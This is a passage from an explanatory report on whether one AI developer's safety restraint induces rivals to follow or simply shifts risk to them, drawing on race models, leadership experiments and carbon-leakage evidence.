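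### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by pressing ahead whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer the outcome where both hold back. In an assurance game, each developer prefers to hold back if its rival does, and presses ahead only if it expects its rival to do so. The same race can be either game, depending on how much winning is worth.

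The table below shows each developer's own payoffs, again using Polborn's formulas, with α set to 3. Each developer can be careful (a 3.3% risk) or loose (6.7%).

| Developer's choice | Prize 0.15, rival careful | Prize 0.15, rival loose | Prize 0.05, rival careful | Prize 0.05, rival loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.039 | −0.051 | −0.009 | −0.061 |
| Loose | 0.058 | 0.003 | −0.025 | −0.043 |

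With the larger prize, being loose has the higher payoff in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the first mover proves that it will be careful, its rival will still choose to be loose. If the rival can also choose levels in between, it may cut back a little because its competitor is weaker, but by less than the first mover did.

With the smaller prize, a developer facing a careful rival does better by being careful too (a payoff of −0.009 rather than −0.025). It was careless only because it expected its rival to be careless. The first mover can correct that expectation by signaling that it will be careful, which is why reassurance works in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

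Even then, a promise alone may not be enough, because a developer that intends to stay loose on safety would make the same promise. It also gains if its rival becomes careful (a payoff of −0.025 instead of −0.043). The first mover needs to take a step that outsiders can check, or one that a developer planning to race would be unwilling to take.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely:

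- The companies trust each other.
- They gain a lot if all of them cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that exploits another's cooperation doesn't gain much.
- They all lose a lot if none of them cooperates.

A first mover can build trust by allowing inspections, and it can limit its own losses by choosing a restraint it can sustain. It has much less control over how much a rival gains by exploiting that restraint, and the two games in the table differ in that gain.

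The level of risk can also change which game the firms are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when the risk is low compared with the profits, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, and he answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both men stated the preferences of players in an assurance game, though someone who planned to race would have reason to give the same answers.

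*Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes it possible to calculate how confident a developer must be that its rival will follow if it slows down first. At intermediate levels of risk, there is one equilibrium in which both developers race and another in which both slow down. In one example, a developer with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along. If the rival slows down too, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. The leader therefore loses 0.005 if its rival keeps racing and gains 0.025 if its rival slows down, so slowing down is worthwhile if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will do the same.

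That calculation assumes each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. When companies keep their newest models internal, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, which makes abandoning restraint more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh found that if firms notice each other's stops too slowly, both may race forever even when prompt detection would have led them to stop. But faster detection doesn't always help. When firms only partly trust each other, each may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop, so neither stops first.

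### Where the chips and staff go

A careful developer can also affect its rivals by freeing up inputs. When the supply of chips is fixed, others take every chip it gives up, but that doesn't always make them more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. More computing power helps with both, but better performance can make a system harder to keep safe, and the parameter θ measures how much harder.

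In the main example, performance and safety work both grow with the square root of computing power. Doubling the computing power a developer uses for both multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 0.84 if θ is 1.5 and by about 1.19 if θ is 0.5. Among identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore reduces safety when θ is above 1 and improves it when θ is below 1. A developer that releases chips onto the market needs to know whether θ is above or below 1 to tell whether the resulting shift of activity to competitors does harm.

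One might respond by giving the more careful developer cheaper chips. Jensen and colleagues tested this by solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameters. Their results depend on what makes a developer careful:

- **It believes safety is expensive to achieve.** Supporting it is better than supporting its rival if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is far more complacent. If the two hold similar views, the same support can reduce safety. The result also fails if every developer can cause a disaster independently.
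- **It expects a disaster to cost it more.** Supporting the less careful rival is often better. Otherwise the rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for it.

A very large subsidy to one developer works in either case. Its competitors can no longer keep up, so it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This assumes that the prize doesn't grow with performance. If it did, even a developer far ahead would have a reason to keep improving performance.

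Developers can buy more computing power after a price change more easily than they can find more researchers, which is partly why Jensen and colleagues chose to model computing power. The supply of experienced researchers is therefore close to fixed in the short run. Researchers who leave a pausing developer because they want to work on the largest training runs will probably join a rival, and they take knowledge with them. Others may have joined the careful developer because of its restraint and would not work for a rival.

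### How harms combine

Carbon emissions add up regardless of who emits them, but the race models combine risks in other ways, which changes how much one developer can achieve alone.

Suppose two developers each run a 10% risk of causing a disaster, and one reduces its risk to 2%. The rival either stays at 10% or loosens its precautions, raising its risk to 12%. In the second case, the leakage rate is 0.25, because the rival's 2-point increase offsets a quarter of the first developer's 8-point reduction.

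| How the harm arises | Before | Rival stays at 10% | Rival loosens to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms add up, as with carbon | 20 units | 12 units | 14 units |
| Each developer can cause a disaster independently | 19% | 11.8% | 13.8% |
| Only the winner can cause a disaster | 10% | 8% | 9.5% |
| The loosest developer alone sets the risk | 10% | 10% | 12% |

The third row assumes that extra care reduces the first mover's chance of winning from 50% to 25%. When the developers' risks are independent, the result is close to the carbon case. When only the winner matters, restraint achieves much less, because the careful developer is less likely to win.

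The last row differs most from the carbon result. With carbon, a cut does net harm only if leakage exceeds 1. If the risk depends only on the least careful developer, any leakage to that developer does net harm, and a cut with no leakage achieves nothing, so restraint can help only if it spreads. If the rival copied part of the restraint and went down to 5%, the risk would fall to 5%.

Different harms probably fit different rows. Harm from scams and cyberattacks carried out with many companies' models adds up roughly as emissions do. Losing control of a system that crosses some unknown threshold is closer to the last row. In *Racing to Ruin*, for example, only the most advanced firm creates new risk, so a leader that stops reduces the risk until its rival overtakes it, but a follower that stops alone doesn't reduce it.

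A country that finds its carbon price is driving industry abroad can lower it, although closed plants may not reopen. An AI developer's ability to reverse course depends on the kind of race it is in. Askell and colleagues distinguish between races with a finish line and perpetual races to stay ahead. In a perpetual race, a developer can hold back for a while, see whether others follow, and speed up again if they don't. A developer that tries this in a race with a finish line may never regain its lead. If progress becomes very rapid, the gap between companies may keep growing, so even a perpetual race can become one-sided.

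### Is the race logic overstated?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the widespread assumption that a developer has too much to lose by slowing down. It lets readers enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety. They want the United States to prioritize improving safety, both alone and with others.

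The models partly support this objection. Their most alarming results depend on the assumption that a small advantage is worth a great deal, which Askell and colleagues point out may be wrong. Later entrants to a market can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies have found that this often outweighs the benefit of being first. In Polborn's model, reducing α from 30 to 3 cuts the risk from 42% to 6.7% without anyone becoming more responsible.

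But the objection doesn't show that competitors will follow a careful developer. Developers act on the risk they believe they face, so in *Racing to Ruin*, one that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely keeps racing even if it is mistaken. In Armstrong's model with known capabilities, the other team overtakes a leader that takes more precautions than its lead allows, even though a disaster would harm both.

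Describing a race as unavoidable can also help cause one. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. In an assurance game, a developer convinced that its rivals will never slow down has good reason not to slow down either, and its rivals can then cite its behaviour as proof that their competitors won't slow down.

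## Experiments on leaders, followers and rivals

Experimenters have paid volunteers to play games that test whether people follow someone who shows restraint. Most of these games are about contributing to a common cause, and one from 2026 simulates an AI race.

### A public-goods game

In a public-goods game, each player can keep some money or put it into a project that benefits everyone. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, used a version with two players. A player who keeps the money gets 40 pence. A player who contributes gives up the 40 pence, and both players then receive a return. If the return is 30 pence, a player earns:

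| Player's choice | Other player keeps | Other player contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 40 | 70 |
| Contribute | 30 | 60 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since keeping always earns a player 10 pence more.

In the leadership version, one player chooses first and the other sees that choice before deciding. A selfish follower who knows the return is 30 pence will still keep the money, so a selfish leader will too. But contributing costs the leader only 10 pence, and the leader gains 30 if the follower contributes. Contributing therefore pays for the leader if it raises the chance that the follower contributes by more than about 33 percentage points.

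### Hermalin's model of leading by example

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader can get rational people to follow when the leader has reasons to mislead them. In the model, the leader knows more than the followers about how worthwhile the cause is, and shows them its worth by making a sacrifice first.

Potters and colleagues built a simple version. The return is 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability, and only the leader knows which. A follower with no other information expects 30 on average and keeps the 40 pence. The leader could say that the return is high, but a leader who knows it is 30 would earn most (70 pence) by talking the follower into contributing and then keeping its own money. Contributing is more convincing, because the leader's best choice depends on the return:

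- **At 0**, a leader who contributes gets nothing even if the follower copies, so it keeps the 40 pence.
- **At 30**, it contributes if it expects the follower to copy, because 60 is more than 40.
- **At 60**, it contributes whatever the follower does.

A follower who sees a contribution can rule out a return of 0. The other two returns average 45, which is more than 40, so the follower contributes too.

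Brandt applied the same reasoning to a country that cuts its emissions to show other countries that cutting is cheap. An AI developer that pauses after alarming internal tests could likewise show its rivals that it believes the results. But the pause is useful information for rivals only if the danger also applies to their own models, and they may suspect another reason for it, such as a shortage of chips.

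Potters and colleagues note that the model leaves out the possibility that one person's contribution makes another's less valuable. Hoel's pessimistic result about unilateral emission cuts depends on that effect. When the model includes it, moving first often lowers total contributions. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) object in *Leadership and Economic Theory* that the model also leaves out a leader's ability to inspire.

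### How often followers copied

Potters and colleagues tested the model on 192 students at the University of Nottingham, who played 18 rounds with changing partners. In half of the sessions only the leader knew the return, and in the other half both players did. The first two rows of the table cover rounds with a return of 30 pence, in which contributing raises the pair's total earnings but lowers the contributor's own.

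| | Only leader knows, choice hidden | Only leader knows, choice visible | Both know, choice hidden | Both know, choice visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who contributed | 15% | 75% | 16% | 27% |
| Followers who contributed | 29% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Contributions per session, all returns (maximum 216) | 77 | 117 | 87 | 81 |

When only the leader knew the return, making its choice visible raised total contributions by about half. Followers copied 81% of contributions and 92% of refusals. Average earnings rose from £10.10 to £11.70 for leaders and from £10.40 to £12.30 for followers.

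When both players knew the return, letting followers see the leader's choice did not raise total contributions. At a return of 30, followers copied a third of the leaders' contributions, just enough for leaders to break even. Followers never contributed after a leader refused. Since most leaders refused, followers contributed less often than when they couldn't see the leader's choice.

In *Leadership in Teams* (2002), Meidinger and Villeval also tested Hermalin's ideas and found that leadership worked more through reciprocity than through information. Potters and colleagues suggest that this is because the game was more complicated and the same people met repeatedly, which gave them more reason to return favours. AI developers also deal repeatedly with the same few rivals, so reciprocity may matter more among them than it did between strangers in the Nottingham experiment.

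### Which leaders do best

Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, compared groups with and without a leader. Groups with a leader contributed more, especially if the leader could exclude members. Whether one person led throughout or members took turns made no significant difference. When groups had to install a leader themselves, only a minority managed to, although groups with leaders did much better. An AI developer cannot exclude a competitor from the market, so it resembles the leaders without exclusion power, who raised contributions less.

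Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) found in *Who Makes a Good Leader?* that groups did best under leaders who were inclined to cooperate. These leaders were also more optimistic about their followers, which fits Brandt's warning that the country most willing to go first probably expects too much of the others. Cooperative leaders contributed more than other leaders, and their optimism explained only part of the difference.

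### Leaders who cut emissions

Other experiments use a public bad, in which players profit from an activity that harms everyone. In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) had twelve groups of five play ten rounds with a leader and ten without. Followers put 15% less into the harmful activity when a leader set a good example. A follow-up, *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment*, found that the same example had a stronger effect when it cost the leader more. For a developer that moves first, the least expensive restraints may therefore also be the least persuasive.

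Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, tested Hoel's model on 120 economics students. The students played as countries, in 24 groups of five, for ten rounds. In half of the groups, all countries chose their emission cuts at the same time, and in the other half, one country chose first. Before playing, the students attended a lesson that explained the selfish strategy and the outcome that was best for the group.

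The table shows average results per round for the simpler version of the game, with profits in thousands of laboratory dollars. Sturm and Weimann found similar results in another version, in which the leading country gained more from total cuts.

| | All choose at once | Leader chooses first | Prediction for selfish players, leader first | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's cut | 40.3 | 53.0 | 18.4 | 79.5 |
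| Each follower's cut | 51.7 | 61.0 | 48.2 | 79.5 |
| Total cut | 247 | 297 | 211 | 397 |
| Leader's profit | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 17.5 |
| Each follower's profit | 43.6 | 47.2 | 36.2 | 60.8 |

Groups with a leader cut a fifth more in total, while the leader earned about 6% less and each follower about 8% more. With only six groups in each version of the experiment, neither the larger cuts nor the leader's lower earnings were statistically significant.

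Groups also differed much more than the averages suggest. Across both versions, the leader in 10 of the 12 groups with a leader tried to set an example by cutting about as much as was best for the group. In three of these 10 groups, the followers did the same until at least the second-to-last round. In the other seven, most followers took advantage of the leader and the few who had followed the example.

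The payoffs in this game imply a leakage rate of 40% if followers are selfish, because each of the four followers would cut 0.1 units less for every extra unit the leader cuts. The real followers instead cut more when their leader cut more. In a comparison across groups in the simpler version, each follower cut an average of 0.58 units more for every extra unit their leader cut. Some of this difference probably reflects leaders responding to followers, since a leader whose group cooperates has more reason to continue.

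Cuts declined over the ten rounds with or without a leader, though less steadily with one. Many people in such games match what others do but give slightly less, and leaders then lower their own contributions to what they expect from followers. If followers give 90% of what the leader gave each round, and the leader matches them in the next, a contribution of 20 falls below 8 by the tenth round. Restraint that developers have to renew with each new model can therefore erode even if competitors match most of it.

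### When nobody knows where disaster begins

Some games add a threshold that triggers a disaster for everyone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that players almost always avoided the disaster if they knew where the threshold was. A known threshold turns the game into an assurance game. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be didn't change this, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

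In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they then tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to undermine collective action. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Players in groups of ten could each buy chips for a common account, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the account paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Ten groups played each version of the game.

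The middle column below is calculated from these payoffs. It shows how much buying one more chip reduces the buyer's own expected loss while the total is inside the uncertain range.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.50 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.75 | 0% |
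| Between 135 and 165 | €0.50 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.15 | 0% |

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Buying one is worthwhile for the buyer in the first two rows but not in the others, and success also ended after the second row. For the group, the purchase is worthwhile even at the widest range, because the chip reduces the ten players' combined expected loss by €1.50 and returns a total of €0.50 to them.

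An AI developer that warns its rivals has the same problem. They may agree that a dangerous level of capability exists but still think their own next step is unlikely to cross it. Pausing can show that the developer believes its warning, but not where the danger begins. Rivals would learn more from a test result they could reproduce on their own models.

A late warning may also be less effective than an early one. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. In three of the four versions, players at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In two of those, they learned in round 6 that the range was narrower. Learning that it was $108 to $132 led players to cooperate more and made disaster less likely, though not reliably so. Learning that it was $84 to $156 did not have this effect.

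Uncertainty about the threshold also weakens pledges. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in earlier threshold experiments, players who knew the threshold generally contributed what they had pledged. When players didn't know it, they pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then contributed less than they had pledged. Still, an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold.

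### An experimental AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a game in which two players acted as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe, and they could see each other's previous choice and position.

Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5. In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both chose Safe and 2 if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

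A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, for a player who always chose it. In the 60% version, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The next table shows how often they chose Unsafe after the first round, alongside the average earnings of pairs who always made the same choice.

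| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the early results.

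Players choose Unsafe so often partly because a tiny lead wins the whole prize. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and one player always chooses Safe. If the other player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for choosing Safe in every round.

A player's choice was most clearly linked to the rival's last move. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe) were about 2.4 times as high as after the rival chose Safe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. However, for a player who had just chosen Safe, the main analysis gives a factor of about 1.9. The preplanned analysis, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others, gives only 1.3, and the result falls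 just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis included the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

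Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who imitate more successful strategies. Each player used one of four:

- **Always Safe**
- **Always Unsafe**
- **Conditionally Safe**, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe**, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move

When success strongly influenced imitation, Always Unsafe dominated at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe was never stable, because a rival could beat it with a single Unsafe move. At 90%, Conditionally Safe did well partly because it stayed half a step behind an Unsafe rival and the loser of the race faced no risk.

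The simulation fitted the participants' behaviour best when success only weakly influenced imitation and players often switched strategy at random. It matched the overall frequency of Unsafe choices but did not identify which strategy each person used, so it is only modest evidence that people reasoned this way. The results still suggest that a developer that shows restraint regardless of what its rivals do is easier to exploit than one that shows restraint only if they do.

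### What the games leave out

The stakes in these experiments were small. Students in the Potters experiment earned £11.52 on average, and those in the Sturm and Weimann experiment about €22. The players also decided alone, with no investors to demand growth and no staff who might leave for a competitor.

In the contribution games, followers could refuse to contribute, but they could not take the leader's customers. The games therefore measure copying and free-riding but not leakage through markets. The leader also began each round with the same opportunities, no matter how much others had exploited it in the previous one, whereas a developer that loses customers has less money for its next model.

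The race experiment comes closer, because an Unsafe player takes 0.4 points of a Safe rival's earnings each round. But that is tiny compared with the prize of 100, and the Safe player can still move just as fast in the next round. The setback also harms only the player who suffers it, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if one company's recklessness could cause a disaster for everyone.

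## How much carbon leakage climate policies have caused

The laboratory games left out competition for customers and investment, but carbon prices have operated in real markets for two decades. According to Chen and colleagues, 38 emissions trading systems covered about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, while many competing firms elsewhere paid no carbon price.

Economists' forecasts of leakage, made before climate policies took effect, mostly range from 5% to 25% of the original emissions cut. Studies done afterward disagree. Most of those on the EU's emissions trading system found little or no leakage through trade in goods, while studies of the Kyoto Protocol, American electricity and Chinese investment found some.

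### Forecasts from models of the whole economy

Most forecasts come from computable general equilibrium models. The modeller divides the world into regions and industries and enters data on who bought what from whom in a base year. Elasticities determine how readily firms switch between inputs, such as coal and gas, and how readily households switch between goods. The computer finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. To forecast leakage, the modeller adds a carbon price in some regions, solves for the new prices, and compares emissions with those in the original run.

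It is often hard to tell why such a model gives a particular answer, because everything in it changes together. *A Model of the Model* (Karney, Fullerton and Baylis, 2025) uses small algebraic models to explain the results of three large ones, and identifies seven economic factors that determine leakage.

*The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared several large models for the Energy Modeling Forum, an international model-comparison group. In every model, a group of developed countries cut their emissions enough to lower the global total by 10%. Leakage ranged from 5% to 19%, with a mean of 12%. All the models used the same base data and policy, so the spread comes from how they represent the economy. Energy-intensive production in the countries that made the cut fell by only 2.8% on average.

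Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 studies published between 2004 and 2012. Without a charge on imports, leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. The lowest estimate was 2% and the highest 41%.

The studies agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Fourteen of the 25 appeared in one special issue of a journal, and most used the same trade database. Branger and Quirion point out that modellers can change their settings after comparing their results with earlier ones, which may make the estimates more similar.

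Chen and colleagues found higher and more varied forecasts for emissions trading systems. Across 25 studies, forecast leakage ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. More than a third of these studies used narrower models, often of a single fuel or a carbon-intensive industry. The sample also included trading systems that cover only part of a country, such as California's.

### Assumptions that change the forecast

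Both reviews found that leakage falls as more of the world takes part, but their estimates of how much differ widely. In Branger and Quirion's analysis, expanding from Europe alone (15% of world emissions) to a group that produces 71% lowers the leakage rate by about 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the rate falls 4.7 points for every additional 10% of world emissions covered, so the same expansion would lower it by about 26 points.

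Which countries join a climate policy can matter more than how many do. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation in which leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's efforts. China has a large market and produces many energy-intensive goods, so its joining left far less unregulated industry to take over production. In another simulation, including fuel-exporting countries was important for limiting leakage through fuel prices.

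Forecasts also depend on how easily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods. Most models treat steel from Germany and steel from India as somewhat different products, and use a number called the Armington elasticity to set how readily buyers substitute one for the other. In Branger and Quirion's analysis, using high values instead of low ones adds about 3.4 percentage points to leakage. Babiker's simulation, described earlier, in which buyers don't care where energy-intensive goods come from, put leakage at up to 130%.

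Climate policies may cause even more leakage through the fuel market. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026) simulated EU policy in *Understanding Carbon Leakage* and found that cheaper fuel caused more leakage than lost competitiveness did, unless fuel supply was very responsive to price and fuel demand was not. They also showed that the two channels reinforce each other.

Forecast leakage is about 8 points lower when a carbon price covers all greenhouse gases, not just carbon dioxide. Allowing firms to meet part of their target by paying for emissions cuts elsewhere has a similar effect. Both give firms cheaper ways to comply, so they don't have to raise their prices as much.

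The reviews disagree about how the type of model affects leakage estimates. Branger and Quirion found that whole-economy models gave leakage rates about 6 points higher than single-industry models, most of which leave out the fuel-price channel. Chen and colleagues found rates 17 points lower in whole-economy models, probably because of the fuels and industries that the narrower studies in their sample covered. Neither result shows which kind of model is more accurate.

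### Imports after the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for some countries but not others, so economists can compare the two groups. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, built a database of the carbon emitted in making traded goods, covering 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They also counted suppliers' emissions, such as those from a power plant that supplies a steel mill.

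They then estimated a gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries from their size, their costs and the barriers between them. They also controlled for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year. For instance, a rise in China's exports would count as leakage only if its sales to countries with Kyoto limits grew faster than its sales to others.

Countries with emissions limits imported about 8% more carbon from countries without them than they otherwise would have. These imports were also about 3% more carbon-intensive. Aichele and Felbermayr found robust evidence of leakage in at least five of the 12 industries. Metals, paper and mineral products such as cement and glass were affected, but textiles and wood products did not seem to be.

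The 8% is an increase in imports, not a leakage rate. To calculate leakage from it, we need to know how much carbon the country's imports contained and how much the country cut its own emissions. Suppose a country emits 100 units of carbon and cuts 7. If its imports from countries without limits contained 25 units, an 8% rise adds 2 units, and leakage is 29%. If they contained 50 units, the same rise adds 4 units, and leakage is 57%.

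Their companion study, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011), found a much larger effect. A country's carbon footprint includes the emissions from making its imports and excludes those from making its exports. Aichele and Felbermayr compared average emissions and footprints in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007. Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce footprints, which, taken literally, means leakage of around 100%.

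This figure is open to doubt because most countries ratified the protocol in 2002, which was also China's first year in the World Trade Organization, and most of the committed countries in the sample were European. Anything else that made Europe buy more from China in those years could look like an effect of Kyoto.

Aichele and Felbermayr tried to solve this problem by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto limits. Membership has no obvious connection with steel or coal, so the Kyoto participation it predicts should be less affected by a country's economic circumstances. But the method fails if countries that joined the court also differed in their trade with China for reasons unrelated to Kyoto.

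The estimated rise in imported emissions, 17 percentage points relative to domestic emissions, is also puzzlingly large. If a country started with equal amounts of carbon in its imports and exports, a 7% domestic cut with an unchanged footprint would raise that ratio by only about 7.5 points. A few small countries with very large imports may have pulled up the average. In 2007, for example, Switzerland's net carbon imports were 156% of its domestic emissions.

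An OECD study, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 49 countries and 14 manufacturing industries over a longer period, from 2000 to 2020. It also finds that when a country tightens its climate policies and others don't, it imports more carbon. Carbon taxes and emissions trading drove the increase by raising both the volume of imports and their carbon intensity. Non-price regulations and support for cleaner technology did not have this effect.

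### Trading systems in Europe and Asia

Chen and colleagues combined after-the-fact studies of emissions trading systems, excluding those with a medium or high risk of bias. In the table below, a positive effect means that activity or emissions rose outside the system. The studies measured different things, so the rows can't be compared, and none of the numbers is a leakage rate.

| What could move | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
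|---|---|---|
| Trade in goods | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Coal-fired electricity | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| Other electricity | 0.39 | −0.05 to 0.83 |
| Emissions within the same group of companies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The result for goods rests on only three studies. One, by Naegele and Zaklan, measured trade under the EU system by both value and carbon content and found no leakage. A more recent study, by Wang and Kuusi, used newer data on the carbon in imports and found a small amount of leakage.

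A multinational could also avoid a carbon price by shifting production between its own plants. Dechezleprêtre and co-authors found no significant evidence of this among companies operating both inside and outside the EU. In China, which tested carbon trading in a few regions before introducing a national system, two studies found that regulated firms transferred emissions to unregulated sister companies.

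Japan provides an example of negative leakage. Companies covered by the systems in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also reduced emissions at their unregulated sites. A company that has learned to use less energy in one building can do the same in its others.

The clearest evidence of leakage concerns investment. Chinese firms covered by the regional trials opened more subsidiaries in places without carbon trading, both in China and abroad. Studies of European companies found similar shifts, especially in industries that trade a lot or have little equipment tying them to one place. One of the European studies concluded that the overall effect was small. A new subsidiary also doesn't show how much production moved.

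### Electricity in the north-eastern United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market for power plants in a group of north-eastern states. These states share power lines with neighbours outside it, so electricity can cross the boundary immediately.

Fell and Maniloff found that utilities inside RGGI imported more electricity, mainly from efficient gas plants nearby, instead of improving their coal plants or switching to cleaner fuels. Chen and colleagues report that two other studies also found gas power outside the region replacing coal power inside it. Falling gas prices also contributed to this shift, and one of the studies attributed more of the growth in gas power to them than to RGGI.

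When electricity generation moves out of a regulated region, the share of emissions that moves with it depends on how clean the replacement plants are. Suppose a coal plant inside the region emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant outside emits 0.4 tonnes. If 100 megawatt-hours of generation move from the coal plant to the gas plant, leakage is 100% for electricity but 40% for emissions. This is the same calculation as risk-weighted leakage, with L = 1 and r = 0.4. A developer that lost work to a rival with better safeguards would likewise reduce the total risk, even if it lost all of the work.

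The coal that RGGI's plants no longer burn can still cause emissions elsewhere. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation study that put leakage at 42% but also reported that American coal exports had risen as power plants switched to gas. Counting those exports and the extra gas production worldwide could push total leakage above 100%. Another simulation estimated 45% leakage for the carbon market in California, which can also buy electricity from its neighbours.

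### Why forecasts and measurements differ

Most carbon prices have been too low to justify the cost of moving production. Suppose a plant emits a million tonnes a year, and moving it abroad would cost the equivalent of €40 million a year, including shipping its product back. Suppose also that the company would lose any free permits if it left.

| Carbon price per tonne | Share of permits given free | Carbon cost avoided by moving | Decision |
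|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 80% | €4 million | Stay |
| €20 | None | €20 million | Stay |
| €80 | 80% | €16 million | Stay |
| €80 | None | €80 million | Move |

Leakage from this plant is zero in the first three rows and could reach 100% in the last. Free permits keep the plant in place only because the company would lose them by leaving. If the company could move and still sell the permits, it would avoid the full €80 million even in the third row.

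Most studies of the EU system cover its first three phases, when industries at risk of leakage received generous free permits. Reviewers' other explanations for the small effect include energy's low share of most firms' costs and firms' ability to pass carbon costs on to customers.

Price cannot be the whole explanation, however. The average carbon price in the Chinese trials was only about $5 a tonne, yet studies covering just four years found that investment moved. Chen and colleagues suggest that other features of a country's economy and its carbon trading system may matter more than price. Opening a new subsidiary in the next province is also much cheaper than moving an existing steel mill abroad.

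Transport costs limit leakage in some industries. Cement is heavy and cheap, so shipping it a long way can cost more than a modest carbon price. Most models leave out transport costs, so they may overestimate leakage for such goods. On the other hand, many models don't allow capital to move between countries, so they leave out leakage through investment.

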